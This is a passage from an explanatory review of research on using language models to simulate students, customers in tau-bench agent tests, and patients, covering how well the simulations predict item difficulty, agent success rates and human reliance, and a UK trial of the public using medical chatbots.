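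Subject matter accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues' models did three times as well on maths as on medicine. The number of steps in a maths problem is visible in its text, whereas a medical question may be hard because few students have heard of a disease. Xiong and colleagues add that medical exam writers follow strict rules against long-winded questions, misleading details and accidental hints, which removes surface features that might otherwise reveal an item's difficulty. Results also vary by topic within maths. For most of the Gemma models, the simulated classes' correlations were between 0.75 and 0.88 on measurement, but only 0.45 to 0.64 on grade 8 algebra.

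The choice of measure matters less. Acquaye and colleagues predicted exact success rates, while the SAT items had only three difficulty labels. If the labels split the items into equal thirds, even a perfect forecast of exact difficulty would have a rank correlation of 0.94 with them. That loss is too small to explain the gap, although it grows if the model also answers with one of three labels.

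It is harder to say how much simulation itself contributes, because results from asking models directly vary so much. When Acquaye and colleagues asked models what share of pupils would succeed on NAEP items, the correlations were close to zero, and GPT-4o's were only 0.01 to 0.15. GPT-4o's direct ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with difficulty on SAT maths, however, and one of Brant and colleagues' models reached 0.45 on the maths part of the Brazilian exam. Simulated classes had a large advantage on the NAEP items, but direct questions seem to have worked unusually badly there, perhaps because of the wording or because all the items in a comparison came from one grade. A designer should try both methods on some items with known results before paying for 300 simulated answers per item.

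Neither study measured level error in success rates.

### Training on students' answers

Training can make a model follow instructions about ability that it otherwise ignores. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, did this for questions with written answers. They had about 85,000 answers to 49 reading questions, each with a score of 0, 1 or 2 from a human marker, and about 10,800 solutions to 50 Java programming problems. Their method has four steps:

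1. They fit an item response model to the real scores, which gives each student an ability and each item a difficulty.
2. They train a small language model to write a student's real answer when it receives the question and the student's ability as a number.
3. They train it further on pairs of real answers to the same question, so that it prefers the one whose score is more likely for a student of that ability.
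4. The model writes thousands of answers to new questions, a second model scores them, and the researchers fit an item response model to the scores.

Suppose a weak student has a 70% chance of scoring 0 on a question and a 5% chance of scoring 2. If the student's real answer scored 0, the training pairs it with another student's answer that scored 2 and rewards the model for preferring the answer that scored 0. Ordinary assistant training would reward the opposite choice.

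On the reading questions, the correlation between the ability in the prompt and the score of the resulting answer was 0.02 without training. It rose to 0.52 after training on real answers and to 0.77 after training on pairs. The gains in predicting difficulty were smaller.

| Method | Reading questions | Java problems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Training on real answers | 0.61 | 0.43 |
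| Full SMART method | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Average difficulty of the most similar known items | 0.60 | 0.19 |

These are ordinary correlations between predicted and real difficulty. Most of the improvement came from training on real answers. On the Java problems, the extra step with pairs slightly lowered this correlation but improved the rank correlation. With about 50 items in each set, differences of this size could be due to chance. The last row shows a shortcut that simulates no students and assumes a new question will be as hard as the most similar old ones. On the reading questions, it did almost as well as training, but it failed on the programming problems.

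SMART sometimes makes items look too hard. On reading questions that required pupils to summarise a main idea or write an introduction, even its strong simulated students often repeated facts from the passage and lost marks. Its models had at most three billion parameters, which may be too small to imitate the best pupils. A designer could therefore get opposite errors from prompting a large model and training a small one.

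Training a model directly on difficulty labels is simpler, but it needs many items. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a small language model, on 1,010 items with known difficulty, and its predictions for new items had a rank correlation of 0.63 with their actual difficulty. GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 with its best settings and no training. Scarlatos and colleagues tried a similar approach with only about 30 training items and got an ordinary correlation of 0.49 for reading and slightly below zero for Java. SMART is better suited to datasets with thousands of answers to a few questions, because it uses each answer as a training example.

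### Describing what students know

Labels such as "weak student" don't specify what the student gets wrong. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (Krishnan and Savelka, 2026) replaces them with descriptions drawn from real data. Krishnan and Savelka sorted students on the British learning platform Eedi into five groups by their patterns of right and wrong answers to maths questions. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a description of each group from the questions on which the group did unusually well or badly. One group, for instance, understood why dividing by a fraction can make a number larger but couldn't carry out the division.

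Claude 3.7 Sonnet then estimated how likely each group was to choose each answer option. A regression model combined these estimates with the question's topic to predict its difficulty. The predictions explained 68.6% of the variation in difficulty, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method on Eedi data.

The comparison is loose, as Krishnan and Savelka acknowledge. Their study used 900 questions, while the earlier one used 327, all without diagrams, and split them differently between training and test items. Each study also estimated the true difficulties separately. Judging by the published figures, the difficulties were more spread out in the newer set, which raises R-squared for errors of the same size. Krishnan and Savelka don't report results for the same method with generic descriptions, so it is unclear whether the five groups produced the gain.

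Zhou and colleagues described each simulated student by the skills the student had and lacked. They used a 15-item test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had taken, and divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. In one version the 32 possible combinations of skills were equally common among the simulated students, and in another they were as common as among the real students. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on, the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 without skill descriptions to 0.86 with the equal mix and 0.90 with the realistic mix. The typical error in estimated difficulty fell from 6.31 units to 1.30 and 0.90.

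The profiles also reduced level error, measured here as the typical error in the predicted share of pupils who would succeed on an item.

| Model | No profiles | Evenly mixed profiles | Realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 26 points | 22 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 47 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 48 points | 16 points | 22 points |
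| Qwen 3.5 27B | 39 points | 38 points | 34 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 38 points | 36 points | 35 points |

Here the more capable models simulated pupils better, whereas Acquaye and colleagues found the reverse with general descriptions of each level. A strong model can apply a precise list of skills, but a weak one may get questions wrong even when the list includes the skills they require. Qwen 3.5 27B, for example, performed only about as well as an average pupil when the profile listed all five skills. Reports that weaker models simulate students better may therefore hold only for prompts that leave the student's knowledge vague.

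Zhou and colleagues estimated the realistic mix from the same pupils' answers to the same 15 items, so it isn't a forecast in the usual sense. The results with evenly mixed profiles are a better guide to accuracy on a new test, and in those the best model was off by 16 points. Subtracting fractions is also unusually easy to divide into skills. A designer who wants to predict whether novices will spot a flaw in a legal argument may not be able to list the skills involved.

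### Pools of different models

A designer can use many models that differ in ability instead of telling one model to play many students. According to Xiong and colleagues, Park and colleagues used a pool of such models in 2024 on questions from a database course, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.35 with those for real students. Wang and colleagues report that the pool had 65 models. Li and colleagues' 21 models gave similar results outside medicine.

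Xiong and colleagues gave 13 models the two medical exams and recorded both whether each answer was right and the probability the model gave to the correct option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 99% and one that gives it 55% both answer correctly, but the item was harder for the second. For the best model on each measure, the probability of the correct option had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.33 on the licensing exam and 0.39 on the physician assistant exam, compared with 0.27 on both exams for correctness alone. The models whose results tracked difficulty best were not always the largest.

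They then combined these probabilities with the pairwise comparisons and simple features such as question length. The best combinations reached correlations of 0.447 and 0.494, about the same as Claude Opus 5 achieved by rating each item once (0.443 and 0.488). Adding the models' own answers to the comparisons raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be chance. The main advantage of the pool is that an exam board can run it on its own computers and keep unreleased questions secret.

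### How many real students a simulation is worth

A small calculation helps to put these correlations in perspective. Suppose 60% of students get the average item right, and the success rates of different items have a standard deviation of 20 points. If *n* randomly chosen students answer every item, the expected correlation between their results and the true success rates is roughly:

correlation = √(*n* / (*n* + 5))

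Ten students would give a correlation of 0.82, which matches the best simulated classroom. Six or seven would match a correlation of 0.75, and one or two would match the 0.45 or so that the best methods reach on medical items. Real students' answers also show which wrong answers people choose and how high scores will be. If individual students' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten scores would have a standard error of about five points, far less than the error in most simulations' average scores.

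For a test of 50 questions, finding ten people from the target group is therefore usually better than building a simulation. Simulations make more sense when there are thousands of candidate questions, because ten people can't answer them all. The designer can use a model to choose a few hundred questions that are probably in the right difficulty range, then have people answer those.

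## Simulated customers in tests of service agents

A simulated customer has to hold a conversation, unlike a simulated student answering a fixed question, and everything it says can change what the agent does next. Companies that build AI agents for customer service use simulated customers to estimate how often an agent will resolve a request before real people depend on it. The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Sierra. In this test, the customer is the weaker solver, and a language model predicts the customer's behaviour by playing the role.

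### How tau-bench works

The original benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task runs in four steps:

1. A language model plays the customer. It receives a task card with the customer's identity, goals and preferences.
2. The agent receives the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. It can't see the card.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer sends a stop signal. The customer never sees the agent's tool calls.
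4. A program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

On one card, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. To score 1, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

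The agent's score depends partly on what the simulated customer does. If the model playing Davis confuses the two amounts and asks for the exchange, an agent that makes the exchange scores 0. If the agent offers to return the wrong item, the score depends on whether the customer notices. The card sets the customer's goals but includes little about how much detail to give in the first message or how carefully to check the agent's proposals, so the model has to predict how a real customer would behave.

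A simple formula shows how wrong guesses can affect the score. Suppose *g* is the share of conversations in which the agent's first proposal is right, and *c* is the share of wrong proposals that the customer catches and the agent then corrects:

Success rate = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *c*

| | *g* | *c* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A with real customers | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Agent B with real customers | 65% | 40% | 79% |
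| Either agent with simulated customers | 70% | 10% | 73% |

Here the simulated customers give all the details at once, which helps the agents, but they approve almost anything, which hurts them. The simulation overestimates agent A by three points and underestimates agent B by six. It also hides B's main strength, getting information out of vague customers.

Yao and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the simulated customer on the airline tasks and read 50 failed conversations for each, looking for customer errors. The customer caused 2% to 4% of the failures. But the same agent's success rate ranged from 30.0% to 40.6% across the four versions. With 150 conversations per version, chance could explain much of that range. Even so, a low rate of obvious customer errors doesn't guarantee an accurate score, because a customer who makes no mistakes can be unusually easy or hard to serve.

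Yao and colleagues also argue that some of the simulated customer's weaknesses are realistic, since real customers vary in skill and an agent should cope with all of them. This argument holds only if simulated customers fail in the same ways as real ones. Handicapped chess engines made many mistakes, but not the ones that weak players make.

Later versions of tau-bench keep the simulated customer. In a telecoms setting, the customer has tools too, so the agent has to guide them through fixing a phone, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version. *J-tau* also warns that, despite revisions, tau-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with more than one valid outcome. *ARGUS* (2026) uses τ³-bench, a corrected version of the second edition. Newer benchmarks also simulate the customer. The instructions in *T1-Bench* (2026) tell the simulated customer not to behave like an assistant,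 but also steer it towards completing the task efficiently, which real customers may not do.

### Replacing the simulated customers with 451 people

In 2026, researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customer on all 165 tasks. Three people did each task, which gave 495 conversations with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Afterwards, the participants rated the agent in a survey. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 language models, including four that other teams had trained to imitate users or other human behaviour.

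To compare the models with people, they created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100:

- Communication style covers features such as message length, politeness and the use of dashes.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer says in the first two messages and how many details, such as order numbers, each message contains.
- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty and the kinds of questions the customer asks.
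- Error reaction covers frustrated or accusing language and changes of plan.
- Calibration is 100 × (1 − ECE). ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across groups of tasks.
- Rating agreement measures how closely the simulated customer's survey answers match those of people.

The first four scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap. The table shows the results for three of the models alongside the result of comparing groups of people with each other.

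| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 48.9 |
| Calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| Rating agreement | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 60.3 |

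DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 models, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. More capable models did not consistently score higher. Among OpenAI's models, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but among Google's Flash models it fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 to 62.4 for Gemini 3.

One sixth of the index is a calibration score, which measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its rate with people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did as well on calibration as a second group of people, although its overall index was among the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B came close, with calibration scores above 91. A designer who only needs a success rate should choose a simulator by its calibration. The full index is more useful for studying the conversations, although even then some of its components matter little. GPT-5-mini used dashes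 in 59% of its messages on a subset of tasks, compared with 1.7% for people, but this difference probably doesn't affect whether an agent finds the right order.

### How the simulated customers differed

The most obvious difference was that the simulated customers gave information more readily than people did. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the human player typed only the name and postcode, later said they weren't sure which order it was, and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages. In a comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

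People were also terser and less polite than GPT-4o. They wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for the model, and used polite words in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%.

The researchers also conclude that simulated customers push back less than people do when something goes wrong. In one airline conversation, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the human player repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, as the customer, apologised and suggested working on another booking. But the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. The researchers counted keywords in all messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake. On the 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, words expressing frustration appeared in 1.3% of messages from both the model and people. Real customers may complain more than either, since someone playing a role has no refund at stake.

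The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models simulated the customer, reaching up to 77.8%, which the researchers call an "easy mode". Its success rate was lower with the four specially trained models than with people, which the researchers attribute mainly to those models struggling to follow complex task cards.

The gap could be larger or smaller with real customers. The researchers used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which people played their role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher had judged good. If it tended to reject terse or awkward customers, the people who remained were more like the models than the original group was, which would make the measured gap too small. People working from a card can also misread it or forget part of it, which could make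 the measured gap too large, because a customer with a real problem is less likely to forget what it is.

The simulated customers were also generous with ratings. GPT-5.1, which was examined closely, rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on being human-like and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again. It rated the agent 0.15 points lower on whether it had completed the task.

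People often disagreed with the database check as well. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still be right, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right order. But a designer shouldn't treat the tau-bench score as a measure of customer satisfaction.

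Better prompts may not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite and put fewer of its words into the first two messages, as people do, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so other prompts may work better. Prompts that specified the proficiency of simulated students had similarly mixed results.

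### Customers in four countries

Another research team compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. About 360 people each completed four shop tasks from a set of 18, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality hints from the task cards for both people and models.

The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. When GPT-4o played the customer, asking it to use fewer polite phrases lowered the agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%. This change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, although with only five runs per task, chance alone would move some of them.

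The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is the average gap, across difficulty levels, between the agent's success rates with people and with the standard simulated customer.

| Group | Success rate with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
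| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated customer matched young speakers of Standard American English best, and speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants worst. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The gap between the two American groups was more consistent and grew with age. If the nine groups were equally large, each had about 40 people, so their exact order is uncertain.

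Telling the model that the customer was a named person from Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos didn't reliably reduce the calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

The researchers also report that tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. When they compared countries, the clearest overestimates were on easy tasks. This pattern probably comes partly from how they measured difficulty. They ran each task five times with simulated customers, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and used the same success rates to predict results with people. A task that failed or succeeded all five times probably did so partly by luck, which would make its success rate too extreme as a prediction.

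We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks with no successes in five runs would then have an average true rate of 14%, and those with five successes would have an average of 86%. Even a perfect simulator would seem to underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on the easiest. Its average calibration error across the six levels would be about nine points, a large part of the 13 to 19 points in the table. Running each task many more times, or using separate runs to sort the tasks and to predict the results, would reduce this error. For comparison, the groups of people in the 451-person study differed from each other by an average of about eight points.

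Sorting the tasks this way doesn't explain why the simulator matched some groups better than others, because the predictions were the same for every group. It also doesn't explain differences in how conversations failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. When the customer was a person, they blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures and the agent for 24.5%. When the customer was simulated, they blamed the customer for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. A developer who relied on the simulated failures might spend time correcting the agent's actions when real customers need more help explaining what they want.

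The 40% figure is far above the 2% to 4% that Yao and colleagues found. Yao's team examined airline tasks and the later team examined shop tasks, but the two teams may also have judged the customer's fault differently. If a customer gives an ambiguous answer and the agent doesn't ask a follow-up question, the failure could be blamed on either of them.

### Do the two studies agree?

In both studies, simulated customers usually made agents look better overall. The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and less often with each of the five groups in the table. The same was true for most general-purpose models in the 451-person study. The overestimate was less than one point for young speakers of Standard American English in one study but as much as 14 points for some models in the other.

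The specially trained models in the 451-person study made the agent look worse, and the four-country study found that simulated customers underestimated the agent on hard tasks. These results don't support a general rule that simulated customers are too easy. A designer can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the correction depends on the model playing the customer, the real customers and the difficulty of the tasks.

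The studies also gave people different instructions. The 451-person study asked participants to follow the personality described on the card, while the four-country study removed such descriptions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also leaves them out when people play the customer, on the grounds that participants bring their own behaviour. This seems better for predicting real customers, since a person asked to play an impatient customer is partly acting out the writer's idea of one.

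*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reuses the conversations from the 451-person study but keeps only 483 of the 495, because the benchmark no longer includes several of the tasks. Removing 12 conversations can hardly account for a gap of ten points or more.

### Why capable assistants make poor stand-ins

The simulated customers may be polite and cooperative because of the training that makes language models useful assistants. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images.

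Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written records from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, people saw compound words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't.

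The researchers gave models the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the session, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the person's next response. They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the real response a higher probability. A model that gives it an 80% chance scores 0.22, and one that gives it 20% scores 1.61. Models get better scores for predicting people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

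They then compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every comparison. The average effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. Domain averages ranged from 0.06 in economic games to 0.18 in language experiments, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

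These effects are consistent but small. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than a random score from the base model about 53% of the time.

The gap grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that new assistants predict people worse than old ones did.

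One possible explanation is that post-trained models are too sure of a single answer, while people's answers vary. Binz and colleagues checked this by counting how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's. If overconfidence were the only problem, post-trained models should have done at least as well on this measure, but they did worse. The researchers suggest that post-training replaces human habits and biases with correct or helpful answers. That would fit the larger effects in reasoning and language experiments, but the researchers didn't test it by changing what the models learned in post-training.

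The study also leaves open how much post-training contributes to the faults of simulated customers. Predicting which key someone presses is very different from playing a confused customer for ten messages. The 31 models in the customer study didn't include matched base and post-trained versions, so its results can't show whether post-training made the simulated customers polite. OpenAI's newer models also scored higher on the User-Sim Index than its older ones, which would be surprising if more post-training always made a model less human-like. Base models aren't an easy replacement, because they haven't been trained to follow instructions such as a task card.

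Binz and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts a person's responses better when given details such as their age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. The effect was between −0.02 and 0.02, which is strong evidence that such profiles add little when predicting one person's next response. Profiles might still help a customer simulator, which is meant to produce a realistic mix of customers.

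Post-training can also make models more human-like if it uses the right data. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of human responses, predicted people better on new tasks, with an average effect of 0.28. Maia's success in chess also came from training on human behaviour. But the four specially trained models in the customer study had indexes of only 46.9 to 67.2, so such training isn't enough if the model can't follow the task card.

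### Simulated reliance on AI answers

A customer also has to decide whether to believe the agent. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether language models could predict this by trying to reproduce an earlier study, Rel-A.I. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects and the opening words expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, which gave 15 reliance rates, one for each combination.

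Wang and Hu asked models the same questions and measured the probability the models assigned to relying on the agent. The table averages the published rates over the five subjects.

| Certainty of the agent's wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Mistral Small had the smallest level error in this test, but it was still off by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 rates. Predicting the overall human average for every condition would have been off by 27.2 points. Both models relied on confident answers far less often than people did, so an evaluation that used them to test whether people trust an AI too much would have seriously underestimated the risk.

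The models ranked the conditions much better. The rank correlation with people was 0.84 for Mistral Small, 0.87 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.88 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Nearly all of that agreement could come from predicting that people trust "I'm certain" more than "I'm not sure". A rule based only on the three levels of certainty would reach 0.94, though Wang and Hu calculated the rule's values from the human results.

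The models were much worse at predicting the smaller differences between subjects, such as people relying slightly more on answers about mathematics than on answers about law. Mistral Small's predictions of these differences were off by an average of 8.3 points, while a prediction of no difference would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that a second study with people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

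In a separate version of the test, giving the models varied personalities reduced their level error but increased their error on differences between subjects. Phi 3.5 mini's average level error fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, while its error on differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the best models of late 2026 might do better. The human data came from only 50 people, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions went with which wording.

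### Can simulated customers still rank agents?

Simulated customers are cheap. Yao and colleagues paid $0.23 per shop task for the model playing the customer and $0.38 for the agent, so running all 115 tasks once at those prices costs about $70. A company can also change one line of its agent's instructions and retest the agent overnight with the same customers.

Repetition also allows a stricter test of reliability. Tau-bench's pass^*k* score is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task *k* times in a row. GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. This would be hard to measure with people, who remember the task after the first attempt. However, when one model plays the customer in all eight runs, the agent meets only variations of the same kind of customer.

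Defenders of simulated customers can accept that the scores are too high and argue that the ranking of agents is still correct, as it would be if every agent gained ten points. *HAS-Bench* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tested whether agents do better when a user takes part in the task. On 60 tasks, every combination of agent and simulated user showed an improvement, though its size depended on which model played the user. The result is therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one model. It could still come from a fault that all the models share, such as the excessive cooperation that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias".

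Neither study that replaced simulated customers with people can settle the question, because each gave people only one agent. The 451-person study also ran five of its simulated customers with a second agent, and the order of those simulators on the index stayed largely the same, but this doesn't show whether simulators rank agents as people would. As with agents A and B, overly helpful simulated customers can hide the advantage of an agent that asks good questions.

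*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes testing simulated users directly, by ranking agents on how these users react to them and comparing the result with a reference ranking. An agent gains points when a simulated user accepts its answer and loses points when the user corrects or rejects it. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the rankings, from 1 if they order every pair of agents the same way to −1 if they order every pair differently. With five agents there are ten pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by 0.2. In the paper, the reference ranking comes from real users' reactions, but the same language model labels the real and simulated reactions, so a bias in its labels could make the rankings look more alike than they are.

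A simulated user can also be bad at conversation but good at judging agents, or the reverse. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests the two separately by having simulated users rank four models, either after reading a real person's conversations with them or after holding the conversations themselves. If the rankings match people's only when the simulated users read real conversations, the designer should have people talk to the agents and use the simulated user as a judge. Training may improve the judging. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing that real people had rated, and found that its trained simulators' ratings correlated better with people's than prompted models' ratings did.

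For now, the most practical approach is to test all the agents with simulated customers, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and report whether the ranking stays the same, as the 451-person study recommends. All the agents should face the same simulated customer, since changing it can move a score by nine points.

The closer two agents' success rates are, the more conversations with people it takes to confirm a difference between them. If both succeed about 65% of the time, confirming a ten-point difference takes roughly 180 conversations per agent, and confirming a three-point difference takes about 2,000. A designer who can run only a few hundred conversations with people should treat agents within a few points of each other as tied, even if a large number of simulated runs shows a difference.

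## Members of the public seeking medical advice from chatbots

Like the customers in tau-bench, people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms choose what to tell it, then decide what to do with its answer. A chatbot's score on medical cases therefore predicts how much it will help them only if both steps go well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They ran the same ten medical cases with chatbots alone, with members of the public using those chatbots, and with simulated patients.

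### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

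The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list, even if other conditions they named were wrong.

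| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

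The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the right answers went missing

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on their own, but one came up in only about 69% of conversations with users, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. At most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition therefore led to a correct answer.

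To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One user with gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The chatbots made mistakes too. In two cases, they gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people who described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words got opposite advice from GPT-4o, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the users had said the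 headache came on suddenly, which could explain some of the difference.

The second loss occurred largely because users had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were only slightly more accurate than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two of the users in the 30 conversations seem to have judged the advice by how human it sounded, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

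The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. Because wrong guesses weren't penalized, a model that lists six conditions has a better chance of scoring than a user who lists one or two. A user might also make a sensible decision without being able to name a disease. Comparing their chosen courses of action is fairer, because models and users could each choose only one. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56.3% and the users less than 44.2%, a gap of about 12 points instead of 60. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users wasn't statistically significant.

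### What better questioning could achieve

A simple formula shows how much each step matters. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up, and *u* the share of those in which the user then names one. If users never think of a relevant condition by themselves, then:

Share of users who succeed = *m* × *u*

With the trial's figures, this is at most 0.69 × 0.50, or about 34.5%. Suppose a better chatbot asked about every missing symptom and raised *m* to 0.95, its value when the model reads the whole scenario. If *u* stayed at 0.50, 47.5% of users would succeed, about the same as the control group with its search engines. To get 80% of users to the right answer, the chatbot would also have to raise *u* to 0.84.

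*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) attributes the drop in the trial largely to users giving incomplete or inaccurate information. That explains some of the first loss, but the second loss was larger.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

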